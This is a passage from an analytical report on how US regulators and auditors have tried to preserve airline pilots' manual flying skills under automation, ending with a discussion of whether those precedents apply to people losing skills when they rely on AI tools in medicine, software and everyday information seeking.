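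The FAA's demand for validated evidence is also one-sided, because it applies to an airline that wants to require ten hours a month but not to one that requires none. Leaving the decision to captains also affects how much practice pilots get, and nobody has validated that policy either. Ebbatson's study and *Flying the Needles* both linked recent practice to better flying, which is reasonable evidence that some quota might help.

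They don't supply the number, though, and until someone tests it, a regulator who requires four a month is guessing. To find the number, an airline could randomly assign pilots to fly zero, two, four or eight raw-data approaches a month, then test them all in a simulator after six months. The quota would be the smallest number at which nearly everyone met the standard. If 95 percent of pilots would pass in one group and 85 percent in another, the usual calculation gives about 140 pilots per group, or 560 in all, for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A large airline could run a trial of that size.

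Hours are a particularly poor unit, because ten uneventful hours spent following the flight director would count. Some pilots couldn't hand-fly that many anyway. Suppose a long-haul pilot makes four flights a month, and each flight includes a total of 35 minutes below 29,000 feet, climbing and descending. Hand-flying all of that time would give the pilot only two hours and twenty minutes a month, even if no colleague ever took a turn.

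The most serious objection is that a quota can make pilots practise at the wrong time. A pilot who is one hand-flown approach short on the last day of the month has a reason to fly one that day, even if he is tired, the crosswind is strong and the airport is busy. The FAA wants the captain to consider those conditions. The tail strike at East Midlands during a hand-flown approach shows that the danger is real, although no quota was involved.

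Most of this objection no longer applies if pilots do the required practice in a simulator, where a bad approach hurts nobody. Counting approaches or manoeuvres also deals with the problem of the ten uneventful hours. The number would still be somewhat arbitrary, but so are many numbers in aviation law. The FAA's own recency intervals of 90 days and six months probably would not meet the standard it sets for airlines' quotas.

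The advice against quotas may also not rest on science alone. ACT ARC is a forum for the US aviation community, and its steering committee unanimously adopted the recommendations behind the FAA's guidance. Airlines would have had to pay for a quota, so a body in which they have a say was unlikely to propose one. The advice may still be right, and the evidence for a quota is indeed missing.

### Compulsory training

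In the US, the binding response to the accidents was a training rule, *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013), published in the Federal Register on 12 November 2013. Its background includes NTSB recommendations and two sections of Public Law 111-216, which Congress passed in 2010 after the Colgan crash. The FAA was therefore required to write this rule, whereas it chose to write the alerts and the circular.

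The rule created section 121.423 of the federal regulations, which eCFR lists under the title *Pilots*. Each airline must give each of its pilots "extended envelope training", which means practice at the edges of the aircraft's normal range of speeds and attitudes, and beyond them. It has to take place in a full flight simulator of Level C or higher, the two most realistic grades. The manoeuvres are:

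- manually controlled slow flight
- manually controlled loss of reliable airspeed
- manually controlled instrument departure and arrival
- recovery from an upset, in which the aircraft has reached an abnormal attitude or speed
- recovery from a bounced landing

Airlines must also train their pilots to prevent stalls and recover from them. Other parts of the training regulations add hand-flown exercises with a simulated engine failure, one on take-off and one on an instrument approach.

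Pilots must repeat the extended envelope manoeuvres every 24 or 36 calendar months, depending on the manoeuvre, according to the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation. The same rule requires airlines to track pilots who perform poorly in training or fail several checks, and to give them remedial training. It therefore includes a set response when someone falls short, a part of a threshold that the guidance lacks.

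The FAA's *Air Carrier Training* states that airlines had until 12 March 2019 to comply, ten years and one month after the Colgan crash. One reason for the long wait was that a simulator that is realistic in normal flight may behave wrongly in a full stall and teach pilots the wrong reactions. The FAA therefore had to issue a second rule, in March 2016, that set new technical standards for simulators. An authority that expects to need a binding requirement for unusual situations should probably start work on the test equipment well before it finishes the wording.

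This rule fits the accidents much better than a general call for more hand flying. It covers the stall that the Colgan captain mishandled and the loss of airspeed readings that the Air France 447 copilots faced. That crash may not be why the airspeed item is on the list, but a pilot who has practised it will have met the problem before. Because the first three items must be "manually controlled", pilots can't meet them with the autopilot flying. That wording doesn't require the flight director to be off, however, so a pilot could fly the instrument departure and arrival by following the command bars.

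The requirement's weak point is the 24-month interval between sessions. Airline pilots keep flying during that time, but they almost never have to recover from a stall on a passenger flight, so they get almost no practice at it. Judging by the research on retention, many will have forgotten a good part of the exercise well before the next session.

The rule is therefore better at ensuring that pilots learn a skill than at preventing its decay. It ensures that all US airline pilots have practised these manoeuvres before they take the controls, and a lack of such practice was a large part of the problem in 2009. It doesn't guarantee how much they remember in the twenty-third month.

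### Recency rules and the autopilot

The 90-day rule for airline pilots, section 121.439 (eCFR), sets stricter requirements for regaining recency than for keeping it. To stay current, a pilot needs any three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within 90 days. To regain recency, a pilot must make three more supervised by a check pilot, including a take-off with a simulated engine failure, a landing from an instrument approach to the lowest height the airline may use, and a landing to a full stop.

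Pilots can stay current with very little hand flying. If a pilot turns the autopilot on at 500 feet after take-off and off at 500 feet before landing, typical rates of climb and descent leave about 15 seconds of hand flying on the way up and 43 on the way down. Over three flights in 90 days, that adds up to roughly three minutes in the air. Many airliners can also land automatically, and the rule's wording doesn't exclude automatic landings, though an airline may have its own policy on whether to count them.

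Section 61.57 applies to pilots more generally, with an exception for airline pilots who meet their own recency rules. It sets two different standards. One, according to eCFR's *Recent flight experience*, requires a pilot carrying passengers to have made three take-offs and landings in the last 90 days as the "sole manipulator of the flight controls". This phrase stops two pilots from both counting the same landing, but it is less clear that it excludes the autopilot.

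The standard for flying on instruments is looser. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) requires the pilot to have "performed and logged" six instrument approaches, along with holding procedures and intercepting and tracking courses, within the six calendar months before the month of the flight. The pilot must do this in real cloud or while wearing a device that blocks the view outside. The rule does not require the pilot to manipulate the controls, and it does not mention the autopilot.

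On a plain reading, approaches flown on autopilot count toward the requirement. A pilot who sets up the approach, engages the autopilot and monitors it down to the minimum height has performed an instrument approach and can log it. After six of these, he can legally fly in cloud the next month, even if he has not steered an approach by hand for half a year.

The rule has some value because setting up an approach gives a pilot practice in reading the chart, selecting the right aids and preparing for a missed approach. These are some of the procedural skills that fade fastest. But if a computer loads the approach and tracks each leg, the pilot may get little practice even in these skills.

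Counting by calendar month loosens the rule further. For a flight on 31 July, the relevant months are January to June. The rule doesn't require pilots to space out their approaches, so a pilot who flew all six on 1 January is still current on 31 July, 211 days later, even with no practice since.

Redrafting the rule would be easy. It could require, for instance, that the pilot fly at least two of the six approaches, in different months, with the autopilot and flight director off. Checking compliance would be harder, because a logbook entry usually gives the type of approach and the airport but not which equipment was on. Pilots would have to start recording that, and an inspector would have to trust their entries or compare them with recorded flight data.

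### The two-condition test

One binding US rule does require testing the same person with and without the machine. It covers charter companies and small commuter airlines, which operate under part 135 of the regulations. These companies normally need two pilots to carry passengers in cloud, but the FAA can authorise some of them to use an autopilot in place of the second pilot. If the autopilot fails, the remaining pilot has nobody to take over the flying or the radio.

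Section 135.297, eCFR's *Pilot in command*, requires every captain who flies on instruments for such a company to have passed a proficiency check within about the last six months. Under paragraph (g), captains who use an autopilot in place of a second pilot must show during the check, without a second pilot, that they can fly competently on instruments "both with and without using the autopilot". They must also handle the radio and comply with complex instructions from air traffic control both ways. With the autopilot on, they must fly as proficiently as they would with a second pilot handling the radio. They need to take this part of the check only once every 12 months.

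Each half of the check can identify pilots the other would miss. Suppose two pilots each score 90 with the autopilot, but without it one scores 85 and the other 60. Both would pass a check with the autopilot on, and both would seem competent to other pilots on ordinary flights. A third pilot might fly well by hand but misunderstand the autopilot's modes, as the Asiana captain did with the autothrottle, and only the half with the autopilot on would reveal that.

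Adding the radio makes the test much more realistic. A pilot who can hold a heading in silence may lose it while copying a new clearance, and this check lets the examiner see whether that happens.

The link between the test and the privilege is probably the most useful feature for anyone drafting a similar rule. The autopilot saves the company a second pilot's salary, and in return the remaining pilot must prove that he can manage when it fails. A pilot who can't pass without the autopilot can still fly with a colleague, so the consequence is proportionate, and the company has a financial reason to keep him in practice.

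The test has limits. The pilot knows it is coming and can rehearse. The examiner can begin an exercise with the autopilot off, which is easier for the pilot than having it fail without warning halfway down an approach. The rule also doesn't give a measure for "competently", so the result depends on the standards that examiners apply. The rule is meant to make flying with one pilot safe, so it is a precedent for how to design a test but not for the view that long use of an autopilot erodes skill.

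### What each form measures

The forms need different evidence, and people can satisfy each of them without having the skill in a different way.

| Form | What it measures | Evidence needed to set it | How someone can satisfy it without the skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guidance (FAA alerts and circular, EASA bulletin) | At most, whether the airline has a policy | That the hazard is real | The airline adopts a policy, and its captains leave the autopilot on |
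| Practice quota (ten hours a month) | Amount of manual flying | How performance changes with the amount of practice | Fly the hours in easy conditions, following the flight director |
| Compulsory training (section 121.423) | Completion of set manoeuvres in a simulator | Which situations crews mishandle, and how long the training lasts | Complete the exercise and forget it before the next session |
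| Recency rule (sections 121.439 and 61.57) | Whether the pilot has done the task lately | How quickly the skill fades | Let the autopilot fly most of each approach |
| Two-condition test (section 135.297(g)) | Performance with and without the autopilot | What standard of flying is safe | Rehearse for the check and stop practising afterwards |

To set the quota, a regulator needs to know how much practice produces how much skill, which is the hardest evidence to get. The answer will also differ between pilots. One may stay proficient on two approaches a month while another needs eight, so a quota of four would waste the first pilot's time and leave the second below standard.

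A test avoids this problem. The authority only has to decide how well people must fly, and each pilot can practise as much as they need to reach that standard. Choosing the standard still takes judgement, but regulators already make that judgement whenever they license a pilot.

This makes the FAA's dislike of quotas easier to defend. The FAA already requires pilots to be able to fly by hand at any time, and it advises airlines to evaluate that ability regularly. If those evaluations measure the ability well, the FAA doesn't need to count hours. But it concedes in the circular that many of the exercises pilots must fly by hand are well known and repetitive and may not measure pilots' underlying skill. It suggests a harder one, a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out, without flight directors, autothrust or guidance from air traffic control. If airlines keep to the familiar exercises,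 a pilot can pass every check and still be unable to fly the aircraft when the automation fails, which makes the case for a quota much stronger.

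## Checking that the skill is kept

A regulator that requires a skill still has to check whether pilots have it. By the end of 2013, the FAA had encouraged airlines to promote hand flying and had published its new training rule. Auditors then concluded that the FAA couldn't tell how much pilots flew by hand or how well.

### The 2016 audit

The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) is an audit that two senior members of the House of Representatives requested because of accidents such as Asiana 214. The auditors visited nine airlines, chosen at random from 81, and the FAA offices that oversaw them. The airlines ranged from United Airlines to small operators such as Kalitta Charters II. The auditors interviewed managers at all nine and pilots at eight, and read 19 of the airlines' plans for initial simulator training.

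| What the auditors looked for | Number found |
| --- | --- |
| Airlines that analysed data on how much their pilots used the autopilot | 2 of 9 |
| Airlines that discouraged manual flying in normal conditions | 2 of 9 |
| Airlines whose initial simulator programmes stated the time spent on manual flying | 0 of 9 |
| Initial simulator plans that specifically mentioned pilot monitoring | 5 of 19 |

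A sample of nine airlines is too small to give precise percentages. By the usual calculation for a random sample, between 3 and 47 of the 81 airlines might have discouraged manual flying. None of the nine had programmes that stated the time, and by the same calculation, at least 56 of the 81 probably didn't either.

The estimate that automation is in use for 90 percent of flight time came from senior FAA officials, who told the auditors that no industry-wide analysis supported it. Scovel (2019), then Inspector General, repeated the estimate to a Senate subcommittee in *Perspectives on Overseeing the Safety of the U.S. Air Transportation System*, citing only the 2016 audit.

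Recorded data suggest that pilots may fly by hand even less than this. *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), a safety advisory from the Regional Aviation Safety Group – Pan America, which is under the UN's aviation agency, reports that manual flight averaged less than five minutes a flight at three large airlines. That is about 4 percent of a two-hour flight, whereas the FAA's 90 percent estimate implies twelve minutes. Forty such flights take 80 hours, roughly a month's work, and would include at most three hours and twenty minutes of manual flight for the two pilots to share, compared with eight hours under the FAA's estimate. Three airlines aren't the whole industry, and the FAA's officials may have been counting something different, but the gap is large enough to matter to anyone setting a quota.

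The auditors also found that neither the FAA nor the airlines tracked which training exercises pilots flew manually. One airline emphasised hand flying for its first officers, while another encouraged crews to use full automation in the simulator. A pilot who conducted evaluations on the FAA's behalf said that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" during a check, to reduce the chance of an error. Passed checks may therefore be poor evidence of how well those pilots fly by hand.

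Opportunities to practise were also shrinking. The FAA had introduced more than 1,550 flight procedures that rely on automated systems, and seven of the ten busiest US airports significantly increased their use of satellite-based arrivals between 2010 and 2013. Pilots could therefore fly manually less each year even if their airline's policy on manual flying did not change.

### The airline with a "low-threat" rule

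One of the two airlines that discouraged manual flying told its pilots to use the highest level of automation and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments. To the auditors, this policy appeared to reflect the FAA's own recommendation, since the 2013 alert had suggested practising when the workload was low. But the airline's senior managers told the auditors that its pilots rarely, if ever, flew in low-threat environments.

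On paper, this airline had done what the FAA asked. Its policy permitted manual flying and described the conditions for it, so an inspector who read only the manual could have approved it. The auditors found the problem by asking how often those conditions occurred.

An inspector can estimate how many chances to practise a policy gives each pilot. Suppose a pilot makes 20 flights a month and 2 percent of them meet the airline's conditions for practice. That is about five flights a year, so if the two pilots on each flight take turns, each gets two or three chances. An airline can calculate the percentage from its schedules and weather records before it adopts the policy. If the result is close to zero, the airline needs to loosen the conditions or provide the practice in a simulator.

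The FAA had given its inspectors no guidance on judging whether pilots had enough opportunities to practise. One inspector might therefore ask for the percentage, while another might only check that the manual had a paragraph on manual flying.

### The dispute over metrics

The auditors recommended that the FAA define metrics airlines could use to train and evaluate pilot monitoring, and develop standards for determining whether pilots get enough training opportunities to develop, maintain and demonstrate manual flying skills.

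Pilot monitoring means watching the flight path, the automation's modes and the aircraft's systems, and cross-checking what the other pilot does. Unaided skill depends on it because a pilot who hasn't noticed a problem won't take over in time. The auditors cited an NTSB study that found monitoring errors in 31 of 37 US airline accidents. Yet FAA inspectors told the auditors that they didn't know how to assess monitoring except by listening for call-outs, the remarks pilots must make at set points or when something changes.

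The FAA only partly agreed with the recommendation on monitoring. It offered to define the monitoring pilot's duties so that airlines could build a curriculum around them, but it did not accept "the development of metrics as the basis for training". The auditors replied that a list of duties was not enough and that airlines needed "metrics or measurable tasks" to evaluate proficiency.

The FAA's short reply doesn't explain its objection, but there are reasonable grounds for one. The research was immature. ACT ARC wrote in Recommendation 16-4 that information to help airlines train pilots in monitoring had emerged only recently, and the auditors themselves thought standards were years away. A poor metric could also do harm. If examiners counted call-outs, pilots would learn to make more of them, whether or not they were paying attention.

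The auditors argued that pilots concentrate on what examiners evaluate. A working group of monitoring specialists had made the same argument in 2014, and it is hard to dismiss given how pilots use the autopilot during checks. The auditors also mentioned better measures than call-outs, such as whether a pilot notices a change in the autopilot's settings or a deviation from the flight path.

A measurable task of this kind avoids most of the problems with call-outs. For example, an instructor could quietly change the altitude set in the autopilot by 1,000 feet and record how long the monitoring pilot takes to notice. A pilot who wasn't watching couldn't easily fake a good result. The airline could try the exercise on a few dozen crews to learn the normal response time before making anyone's licence depend on it. The auditors had the better argument on this point, even if the FAA was right that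 nobody yet had a complete set of standards.

Congress sided with the auditors later that year. Section 2102 of the U.S. Congress' *FAA Extension, Safety, and Security Act of 2016* (2016) gave the FAA 180 days to develop "metrics or measurable tasks" for monitoring, the auditors' own phrase. It also required the FAA to verify that airlines train pilots to control the flight path without the autopilot, and to give inspectors guidance on tracking and assessing pilots' manual proficiency.

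### What became of the recommendations

Both recommendations were still "open and unresolved" when the auditors published. The FAA had accepted the recommendation on manual flying and said its 2013 training rule already addressed it. The auditors objected that the FAA hadn't explained how it knew the rule's extra manoeuvres would give pilots enough practice.

In January 2017 the FAA published a revised circular on the monitoring pilot's duties, within the time it had promised. Scovel told the Senate in March 2019 that the FAA "has taken steps to emphasize the importance" of manual flying and monitoring, as his office had recommended. In his remarks on automation he didn't mention metrics or standards, or whether his office had formally closed either recommendation. His statement is weak evidence that anything had changed, because the 2016 audit had used almost the same words about the FAA's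 efforts before the recommendations took effect, and had said the FAA should do more.

A formal closing wouldn't have shown that the guidance worked either. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's public *Recommendation Dashboard* gives the date a recommendation closed but not the evidence that satisfied the auditors. They can reasonably close a recommendation to issue guidance once the guidance exists, before anyone knows whether it works.

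The Flight Safety Foundation's *U.S. Lawmakers Want Evaluation of Foreign Pilot Training* (2019) reports that House committee leaders asked the Inspector General in March 2019 to evaluate how the FAA had carried out the automation section of the 2016 act. The request followed two Boeing 737 MAX crashes and also covered pilot training abroad.

The resulting audit, *FAA Has Opportunities To Better Inform International Pilot Training for Boeing Aircraft* (2022), dealt mainly with training abroad and left the FAA's process for setting US airlines' training requirements to a future audit. The FAA told the auditors that it required US airlines to have policies on managing automation, but the auditors found no such requirement. Of the 29 national authorities that answered the auditors' survey, 22 reported having one.

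The auditors recommended that the FAA write guidance on these policies and then validate that airlines' policies, procedures and training were consistent with it. The FAA agreed and published *Flightpath Management* four months later. Validation is better than issuing an alert and hoping that airlines follow it. But it checks documents and training, and the "low-threat" airline shows that a consistent document guarantees little, so someone still has to test the pilots.

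### Predictable and unexpected tests

Airline pilots usually know roughly what a check will contain, so they can prepare for it. The 2016 audit summarises a 2013 NASA study in which pilots faced some abnormal events in the scripted, predictable form common in airline training, and others less predictably, as they would on a real flight. The researchers concluded that what pilots learn and practise in training may not carry over well to real flights. They suggested turning off the automation's alerts in training so that pilots learn to recognise abnormal situations themselves.

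A scripted engine failure tests whether a pilot can carry out the procedure, but it barely tests whether he can recognise the failure, because he is expecting it. Failing to recognise what was happening was much of what the Air France 447 copilots got wrong.

In its 2022 circular, the FAA advises airlines to add unexpected scenarios to the familiar exercises. It suggests startling events, system failures, bad weather, and heavy traffic that leads controllers to change their instructions several times during an approach. It also mentions subtle degradation of the controls or guidance, which is probably the most useful idea because the pilot gets no alarm when the test begins. Its recommended scenarios include a go-around from an unusual height and a recovery after the automation enters a state the crew didn't intend.

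If an airline gives the same hidden fault to 1,000 pilots over six months, most will have heard about it long before their turn, so it will no longer surprise them. An examiner needs to draw scenarios at random from a pool and keep adding new ones. The scenarios also have to be about equally difficult, or a pilot could fail because of an unlucky draw.

That fairness problem is a reason to use unexpected tests first to assess the training programme rather than to decide whether individual pilots keep their licences. An airline could randomly assign pilots to face the same failure with or without warning. If 95 percent of the warned pilots met the standard but only 70 percent of the others did, the ordinary check would be missing a serious weakness. About 35 pilots in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that large, so even a fairly small airline could run the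 trial.

A few warm-up runs restored performance in the 1972 spaceflight study, and the same seems to be true of flying. The Pan-American advisory quotes a 2011 thesis by Puentes, which reports that flying skill returned "up to 75 percent, in as little as five minutes of practice" after a break. Examiners therefore shouldn't allow a warm-up before the check.

### Comparing the sources of data

Simulator tests are expensive, so an airline can run only a limited number. In its circular, the FAA suggests validating policies on manual flying with several kinds of data, each of which misses something different.

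| Source | What it measures well | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flight recorders | Time with the autopilot off, and deviations from the intended speed and path | What the pilots noticed, and how they would cope with a rare failure |
| Observed flights | How crews divide the work, and which errors they catch | Behaviour that changes when an observer is present, and rare failures |
| Simulator checks | Performance in emergencies too dangerous to practise in the air | Skill in situations that the pilot hasn't rehearsed |
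| Pilot surveys | What policies pilots work under, and why they avoid manual flying | How well they fly |

Flight recorders are the best source for how much pilots practice flying by hand, because they cover every flight and don't depend on memory. They are less reliable for judging skill. Pilots tend to fly by hand in good weather, and those who choose to do it may be the better ones, so small deviations on manual approaches don't show that other pilots could fly as well. A fair comparison would have to match the weather, the airport and the type of approach, and include pilots who hadn't volunteered.

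Collecting flight data can also discourage pilots from practising manual flying. Many airlines routinely search their recordings for flights that exceed set limits, and an approach flown by hand is more likely to exceed one than an approach on autopilot. If pilots avoid manual flying for this reason, an airline could record fewer such events while its pilots lose skill. The Pan-American advisory urges pilots not to let fear of being flagged stop them from practising. It also asks airlines to dispel the belief that manual flying leads to punishment and to accept more variation while pilots regain their skill.

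Observers can see things that a flight recorder doesn't capture. If the flying pilot is about to climb through an assigned altitude and the monitoring pilot stops him 200 feet below it, the recorder shows a normal level-off, while an observer sees one pilot's error and the other's good monitoring. Few observed flights will include an automation failure, though, so they are mainly evidence about ordinary work.

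Surveys can reach far more pilots. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, received 5,650 responses to a survey on manual flying. The overall results listed in the advisory are mostly opinions: manual skills remain essential, pilots can lose them without regular practice, and pilots need to be able to take over when automation fails. IATA also concluded that a significant number of pilots had experienced some loss of skill. The large sample reduces random error, but it doesn't correct for pilots' poor judgement of their own ability or for the possibility that the most worried pilots were the most likely to respond.

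The answers about policy and practice are more useful. In Latin America and the Caribbean, 62 percent of respondents said their airline did not allow and support unrestricted manual flying, and 70 percent said it allowed and supported manual flying within specific limits. Pilots at the "low-threat" airline could truthfully have given the same two answers. A better question would have been how many of their last 20 flights met the limits.

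In that region, 28 percent of respondents said their recent manual flying was limited to take-off and landing. Only 1 percent reported flying manually during high-altitude cruise, where crews normally have to use the autopilot.

No single source of evidence is enough, and disagreements between sources can be informative. If recorders show plenty of manual flying but pilots do badly in unexpected tests, the pilots are probably practising the wrong things. The regulator should rely on the recorder data when pilots report frequent practice but the recorders show four minutes a flight.

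### Whether the requirements worked

The main official documents since the 2013 guidance and the training rule don't show whether pilots now handle aircraft better or crash less often. Scovel testified fifteen days after the 2019 deadline, too early to see an effect. The 2022 audit lists what the FAA had done, such as training representatives of at least 73 countries, but doesn't measure how pilots flew afterwards. The FAA's circular still describes the loss of manual skill as a potential vulnerability. The Pan-American advisory's chart of fatal accident rates supports the safety benefits of newer aircraft but can't isolate the effect of a training rule.

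Accident counts would be of little help in any case. According to Scovel, no passenger died in an accident on a US airline between the Colgan crash in February 2009 and April 2018, when an engine failure on a Southwest flight killed a passenger. The record therefore had hardly any room to improve even before airlines had to comply with the rule.

Suppose that, under the old training, one US airliner would crash through mishandling every ten years on average. If the rule had no effect, there would still be a 5 percent chance of going 30 years without such a crash. A regulator would therefore have to wait about 30 years for a clean record to be convincing evidence that the rule had worked, even if it had prevented every such crash.

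A regulator could learn much sooner from how pilots perform in unexpected tests. Some training sessions are 24 months apart, so at any time some pilots have trained within the past month and others nearly two years ago, which makes it fairly easy to compare them. An airline could pick pilots at random from both groups and give them the same unannounced loss of airspeed readings. If 90 percent of the recently trained pilots coped but only 65 percent of the others did, the interval would be too long. The study needs no data from before the rule, but it measures only how long the effects of training last.

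To measure the rule's effect, a regulator would need test results from before and after the change, and a comparison group. The FAA gave airlines more than five years to comply, so in principle it could have compared those that changed their training early with those that waited. Suppose the pass rate on an unexpected test rose from 60 to 80 percent at the early airlines, and from 60 to 70 percent over the same period at those that waited. The rule's estimated effect would be 10 percentage points, because the other 10 would probably have come anyway. That estimate could be too high if the early airlines were already better at training. Assigning the starting dates at random would remove most of that doubt.

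The US has probably lost the chance to do this for the 2013 rule. Every airline has had to comply since 2019, and the auditors found that nobody was tracking beforehand which exercises pilots flew by hand. A regulator planning a new requirement would have to run the initial tests before publishing even a draft, because some airlines would start changing their training as soon as they read it.

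## Judging whether the precedents apply to AI

Researchers who write about AI and human skill often draw on the airline studies. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) builds on the "irony of automation" that Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) takes the finding that pilots' cognitive skills fade and applies it to AI tools that help people check information. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) credits flight simulators with maintaining manual competence at airlines. The evidence for that claim is weaker than the paper suggests, because federal auditors found that none of nine airlines' initial simulator programmes stated how much time pilots spent flying by hand.

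*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) is more cautious. It calls aviation the best-established template for skill loss under automation. But it says the field evidence on AI itself consists of one contested study and some small or correlational findings, while a large body of evidence from earlier technologies points the other way.

None of these works rejects the analogy. But even if skills fade the same way, a requirement that works for pilots may not work for AI users, because aviation's rules depend on circumstances that AI use often lacks.

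### Five conditions

The table compares three uses of AI against five conditions that helped aviation set its requirements. An endoscopist is a doctor who performs colonoscopies, using a camera on a flexible tube to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI system marks suspicious spots on the screen.

| Condition | Endoscopist with AI detection | Software developer with a coding assistant | Member of the public with a chatbot |
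| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People can do the task without the tool | Yes | Usually, but more slowly | Sometimes |
| There is an agreed standard | Yes, a detection rate | For the software more than for the developer | No |
| Someone can withhold a licence | Yes | Rarely, but an employer can restrict access | No |
| Failures come to light | Slowly, if at all | Often, when the software breaks | Seldom |
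| People trained before the tool arrived | Most senior doctors | Most senior developers | Adults, but not today's children |

If an examiner switches off the autopilot, the same two pilots are still there to fly the aircraft. AI can also reduce the number of people an organisation employs, so the organisation may be unable to do its work without AI even if every remaining employee can do the task unaided. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a Swedish breast-screening trial with 105,934 women. AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44 percent. If a screening programme cut its staff by the same proportion, those who remained could read only 56 of every 100 examinations during an AI outage, even if they had kept their unaided skills.

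It can also be hard to make sure the tool is off. In trial runs of an experiment with online workers, 35 percent of those who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway (Shen and Tamkin, 2026, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*). After a stricter warning, about 25 percent still did. The researchers had to change platforms and check screen recordings before they could trust the comparison. Employers who set unaided tests for staff working from home are likely to face the same problem.

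Colonoscopy has an agreed performance measure, the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Much other work has no comparable measure. Shen and Tamkin had to write their own quiz to measure how well developers understood a programming library, and went through five versions. Other professions could probably agree on tests for well-defined tasks. For open-ended work, such as drafting a business strategy, examiners may never agree closely enough to justify failing anyone.

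Regulators enforce most of the aviation rules by withholding licences. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes US rules for nuclear reactors that go further. To stay active, a licensed operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter, and anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Every operator also takes an annual test. This is a binding practice quota outside aviation, but it counts ordinary shifts, not work done without automation.

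Gan and Gan propose the same three elements for people who check AI output: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a periodic unaided test, and a supervised return for those who fall below the minimum. A software company could adopt this without a state licence, because it already controls who may approve changes to its systems.

AI errors can stay hidden for years in ordinary results, whereas a plane crash leaves wreckage and recordings and leads to a public investigation. Sánchez gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of the cases and that about 88 percent of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not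 work out these rates. A regulator that waits for an AI equivalent of the Air France 447 crash may therefore let harm accumulate for a long time.

The last condition is temporary. Most senior doctors and developers learned their work before they had AI, so they can teach and examine newcomers in working without it and serve as a comparison for them, but there will be fewer of them each year. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that users may never develop the basic skills for tasks they hand to AI agents. This can happen even to experienced developers, for example when they use an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. An authority that wants a baseline, or enough instructors, should therefore act sooner than the US Navy did.

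### Licensed professions and the public

Medicine meets most of these conditions. A medical regulator could set a minimum unaided detection rate for endoscopists and require those below it to retrain before they work alone. The regulator would still have to find out how high the rate should be, but aviation already has rules of this form.

Hardly any of this carries over to the public's use of chatbots for information. Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together probably never could have worked it out alone. Before chatbots, she would have asked a pharmacist or read the leaflet. She might instead lose the skill of finding a reliable source and noticing when an answer doesn't fit. There is no agreed standard for that skill, and nobody has the power to stop her from asking a chatbot. If the answer is wrong, she may never connect it with its effects on her.

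Testing everyone would also be impractical, because one hour a year for each of 50 million adults adds up to about 28,000 working years annually. Governments can still act through schools, which already test what pupils can do without help, and through rules for the companies that make chatbots. But a pilot's licence is a poor precedent for either, because it works by withholding a privilege from an identified person who does a defined job.

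### Failures that give no warning

An autopilot often disconnects when something goes wrong, and a satellite receiver that loses its signal usually raises an alarm, so the user knows to take over. An AI system may instead keep producing wrong answers that look as plausible as its correct ones. The user then needs to recognise the error, because being able to do the task unaided doesn't help someone who doesn't realise she needs to.

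Pilots and navigators also face silent failures, as the Asiana crew, the officers of the *Royal Majesty* and the 747 pilots in Casner's study did. The precedents therefore cover this kind of failure, but they mostly show that people cope with it badly.

Experiments with wrong AI advice are also discouraging. Sánchez reviews one in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong, compared with 82 and 46 percent for very experienced radiologists. The system was simulated, its error rate was far higher than a hospital would tolerate, and no patient was at risk, so the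 size of the effect in practice is unknown.

A missing warning can do similar damage. In another experiment, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader found 71 percent without the prompts and 39 percent with them. The study was small, and its cases included an unusually large number of AI errors. Since these readers could find most of those cancers on their own, they might well have passed an unaided test and still missed them when working with AI.

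The same wrong advice impaired physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert, so the problem may not be specific to machines. Asking a colleague is therefore only a partial remedy, particularly if the colleague has seen the same AI output.

The two-condition test for charter captains covers flying with and without the autopilot. For AI, the examiner should add a third condition, in which the tool is on but gives wrong output. Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors in otherwise verified work and counting false alarms as well as misses. If only misses counted, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

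*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) describes a practical version for beginners. Participants first built a working course-enrolment program, some of them with AI. The experimenter then switched off the AI and planted a fault by removing the instructions that made the program wait for its database. Participants had 30 minutes to find the cause and repair it by hand. This tests whether people understand code they have supposedly written, but not whether they would have noticed the fault, because they knew that something was wrong.

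Organisations also need to test the AI itself. Gan and Gan recommend scoring it regularly on new cases from current work, because a falling score can show that the AI is failing before anyone declares an outage. The hospitals that used the sepsis model could have done this, but an individual doctor could not.

### Colonoscopy without the AI

The best-known evidence of skill decay among AI users comes from four Polish endoscopy centres. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI detection. The adenoma detection rate fell by six percentage points, which would mean that doctors found adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000 examinations.

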